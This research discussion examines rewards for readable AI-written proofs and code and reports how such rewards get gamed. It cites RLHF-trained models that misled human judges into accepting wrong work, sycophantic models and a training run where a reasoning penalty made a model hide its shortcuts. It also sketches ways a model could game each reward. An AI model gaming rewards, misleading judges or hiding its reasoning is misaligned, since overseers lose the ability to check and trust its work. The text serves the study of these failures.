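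However, unusual text is often bad. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that when researchers make a model choose improbable words, the result is often defective. It is therefore reasonable to prefer familiar text when nobody can check the work, but familiarity is a poor guide when somebody can. Developers could reduce the harm from this preference by comparing only write-ups of the same argument. The reward would then influence how a model explains an unfamiliar idea, without giving it a reason to avoid the idea.

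### Rewarding brevity

Length costs almost nothing to measure. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common formula for a solution of L tokens:

reward = 1 − γL if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point minus 0.0001 per token, and a model writes four correct solutions, three with 1,000 tokens and one with 5,000. The short ones earn 0.9 each and the long one earns 0.5, so the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. If training scores each solution by how many standard deviations it is from the mean, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the long one scores −1.73. Training therefore discourages a correct solution, even if it was long because it included the steps a reader needs. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often makes models perform worse.

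*Learning When to Stop* (2025) uses a gentler version that adjusts the rewards of correct answers only, and the adjustments add up to zero. In the example, each short solution would gain 0.1 and the long one would lose 0.3. The model can therefore raise the group's total reward only by getting more answers right, not by writing less.

The size of the penalty matters too. *ExpThink* (2026) reduces the reward for correct answers that are too long. When the researchers reduced it to zero, the same as for a wrong answer, the model learned to write very short responses. Compared with the researchers' preferred setting, a mild penalty that left long correct answers 0.7 of the full reward raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points on most benchmarks but made responses over 50% longer. *DLER* (2025) compared several penalties under one improved training method and found that changing the penalty only traded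 accuracy against length.

These experiments penalised the length of the chain of thought, mainly to reduce computation. Penalising only the length of the final output might reduce accuracy less, because the model could still think at length before writing. This is safest for Lean proofs, because the kernel can recheck them. But a model can still shorten the source by calling an automatic tool that hides the argument a reader wanted to see.

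### Rewarding experts' ratings of style

Experts can recognise qualities that a word count doesn't measure, such as how well a lemma was chosen. But their time is expensive, and their ratings partly reflect taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that when raters disagreed about the style of AI responses, the cause was often personal preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that hurried raters may rely on superficial features, and recommends letting them answer "cannot judge" without a penalty. Experts rating long proofs need that option because they may have read only a small part, such as 50 pages out of 900.

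A model can game experts' ratings of its style with confident, polished and conventional writing. Developers can limit this by having someone else confirm that the work is correct before the experts rate its style. If a single rating covers both, good style can make up for a mistake.

### When training on approval made errors convincing

Researchers noticed this problem before reasoning models became common. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer responses that match their own views, and that training on such preferences can make models less truthful, according to the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026).

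A year later, Wen and colleagues found that training models on approval made them no more accurate but led judges to accept more wrong work. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. The judges, 35 experienced readers, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test.

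For the story questions, the reward came from a model trained to imitate human ratings, either of similar arguments or of chatbot responses in general. There weren't enough human ratings for the programs, so the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that judges usually wrote two or three simple tests, and this reward matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as their verdicts matched each other.

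| Reward used in training | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Imitated ratings of chatbot responses | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple tests of the program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless. Its wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the judges relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

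In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this experiment. The reward model for story questions never received the story, so it couldn't identify the right answers. The model being trained received only the beginning, and for more than 85% of the questions that wasn't enough to work out the answer. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

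Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole difference. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with human judges. They still think training on approval can teach models to mislead people, but they doubt that the original experiment shows how often ordinary training does so.

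The criticism is convincing for ordinary training. But a judge who can't see the story is in much the same position as an expert who has one afternoon to rate a 900-page proof. Neither can check whether the work is correct, so both reward whatever sounds plausible. The original experiment is still a useful warning against using approval as the reward when nobody has been able to check the work.

*Verbal tics* reviews later studies showing that people can also prefer responses that serve them badly. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer, the models made more factual errors and agreed with more false beliefs. Their standard benchmark scores held up, so a developer checking only those scores would have missed the damage. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments, 2,405 participants preferred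 and trusted the more validating assistants.

### Rewarding acceptance by a weaker model

A weaker model can judge millions of solutions for the price of the computing. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* lists several known biases of AI judges, which tend to prefer longer answers, their own writing, text they can easily predict, and the work of closely related models. A model in training could therefore earn a higher score by padding its solutions or imitating the judge's style.

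Prover-verifier games reduce this risk, but only for tricks that the sneaky prover finds. The reward should also require a correct answer, since rewarding convincingness alone did not significantly help human judges in OpenAI's pilot study, although that study was flawed. Even then, success with a weaker model covers only part of what readers need. Roytburg and colleagues ranked 12 models on five measures of length, repetition, backtracking and usefulness to weaker models, and none ranked in the top three on all five.

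### Rewarding readers' success at finding planted errors

Researchers could also turn an experiment with planted errors into a direct reward for checkability. Each reader would get either a correct or a flawed copy of a solution, and the reward would be

share of flawed copies rejected − share of correct copies rejected.

If readers reject 70% of the flawed copies and 10% of the correct ones, the reward is 0.6. A style that makes readers reject everything or accept everything earns 0.

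*Ockhamareto* (2026) uses a similar reward for software tests. A model writes a set of tests for a function, and a program runs them on the correct function and on versions with planted faults. The reward is 0.2 times the share of tests that the correct function passes, plus 0.8 times the share of faulty versions that the tests catch. It deliberately excludes coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. A model could raise coverage with a test that merely confirms that the function returns something. A proof has the same weakness if it mentions every step but gives the reader no way to check them.

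Measuring this reward with human readers would take a lot of time. To reliably distinguish a style that lets readers catch 60% of errors from one that lets them catch 70%, researchers would need about 350 readings of flawed copies in each style. At an hour each, that is 700 hours, plus the time spent on correct copies. Developers could still run such experiments occasionally to check whether a less labor-intensive reward is helping people.

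A model could also game this reward by writing every number twice. A reader would then easily notice when someone had changed one copy, but would miss a number the model had miscalculated, because both copies would agree. The planted errors therefore need to resemble the model's own mistakes, and the experiment should include some natural errors that experts have already found.

| Reward | Main cost | How a model could game it | Whether to reward only correct work |
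|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Lost accuracy | Omit hard steps or hide them in automation | Yes, or a short wrong answer can win |
| Experts' ratings of style | Expert time | Write confidently and conventionally | Yes, and someone else should check correctness |
| Acceptance by a weaker model | Computing and lost accuracy | Exploit the judge's biases | Yes, apart from the sneaky role in training |
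| Success at finding planted errors | Many hours of reading | Make planted errors conspicuous but not natural ones | Yes, because the method needs a correct original |

The last column is a serious limitation for science and open problems, which usually have no answer key to train on.

### Why the chain of thought is different

All four rewards are safer when they apply only to the work product. If a proof omits a necessary step, a careful reader can notice the gap and reject the proof. People read a chain of thought partly to see whether the model is cheating. If the model stops writing about a shortcut but still takes it, the reader may see no sign of it.

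*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this seems to have happened. A penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

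*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a forum page, quotes more detail from Google's safety report. The 61% refers to how often words related to shortcuts appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If shortcuts themselves became 26% more common, there would have been 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to 459, while mentioned shortcuts would have fallen only from 888 to 801. Anyone who judged the model by how often those words appeared would have thought it was improving when it was getting worse.

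The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. But Google reports a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the model's reasoning into account, and the discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the model to discuss shortcuts less, though not that it caused the extra shortcuts. It also suggests that developers can penalise bad solutions without making the model less candid in its reasoning, at least in a run of that size.

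Rewarding elegant reasoning could teach a model to omit failed approaches, guesses and numbers copied from the test data from its chain of thought, because admitting to them makes the reasoning less elegant. If people need a readable argument, the developer can ask the model to write one as part of its final output and reward that instead. A separate model could also write that argument from the reasoning, which would leave the original model's training unchanged.

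### When a reward pays for itself

Suppose a reward for readable code saves each of n readers s hours, at a cost of w dollars an hour. It adds k dollars of computing per program, and it raises the chance of a faulty program by δ, where each fault costs F dollars to repair. The reward is worthwhile if

n × s × w > k + δ × F.

Wen's student judges took about nine minutes to check a short program. Suppose a throwaway script takes just as long, and a more readable version saves three of those minutes. A safety-critical library has 20 readers over its lifetime, and each saves ten hours. The remaining numbers are also made up, with readers costing $100 an hour and accuracy falling by five percentage points in both cases:

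| | Throwaway script | Safety-critical library |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1 | 20 |
| Value of reading time saved | $5 | $20,000 |
| Extra computing | $1 | $1,000 |
| Cost of lost accuracy | 5% of $100 = $5 | 5% of $20,000 = $1,000 |
| Net result | $1 lost | $18,000 gained |
| Readers needed to break even | 1.2 | 2 |

The script loses money if it has only one reader, and the loss rises to $6 if its user runs it without reading it. The library recovers its cost once a third person reads it.

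This calculation assumes that someone finds every fault before it does harm. For a safety-critical library, the faults that nobody finds matter much more. Suppose that without the reward, 10% of libraries have a serious fault and reviewers catch 80% of these, so 2% of libraries go into use with one. With the reward, 15% have a serious fault, and if reviewers still catch 80% of these, 3% go into use with one. If each of those faults costs $10 million, the extra percentage point costs an average of $100,000 per library, far more than the $18,000 gained.

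If reviewers catch 90% of faults with the more readable code, only 1.5% of libraries get through with a fault, which saves another $50,000 per library. The reward breaks even when reviewers catch about 85.5% of faults. A developer of safety-critical software therefore needs to know whether readable code helps reviewers catch more faults, and can't learn that from how many hours reviewers save.
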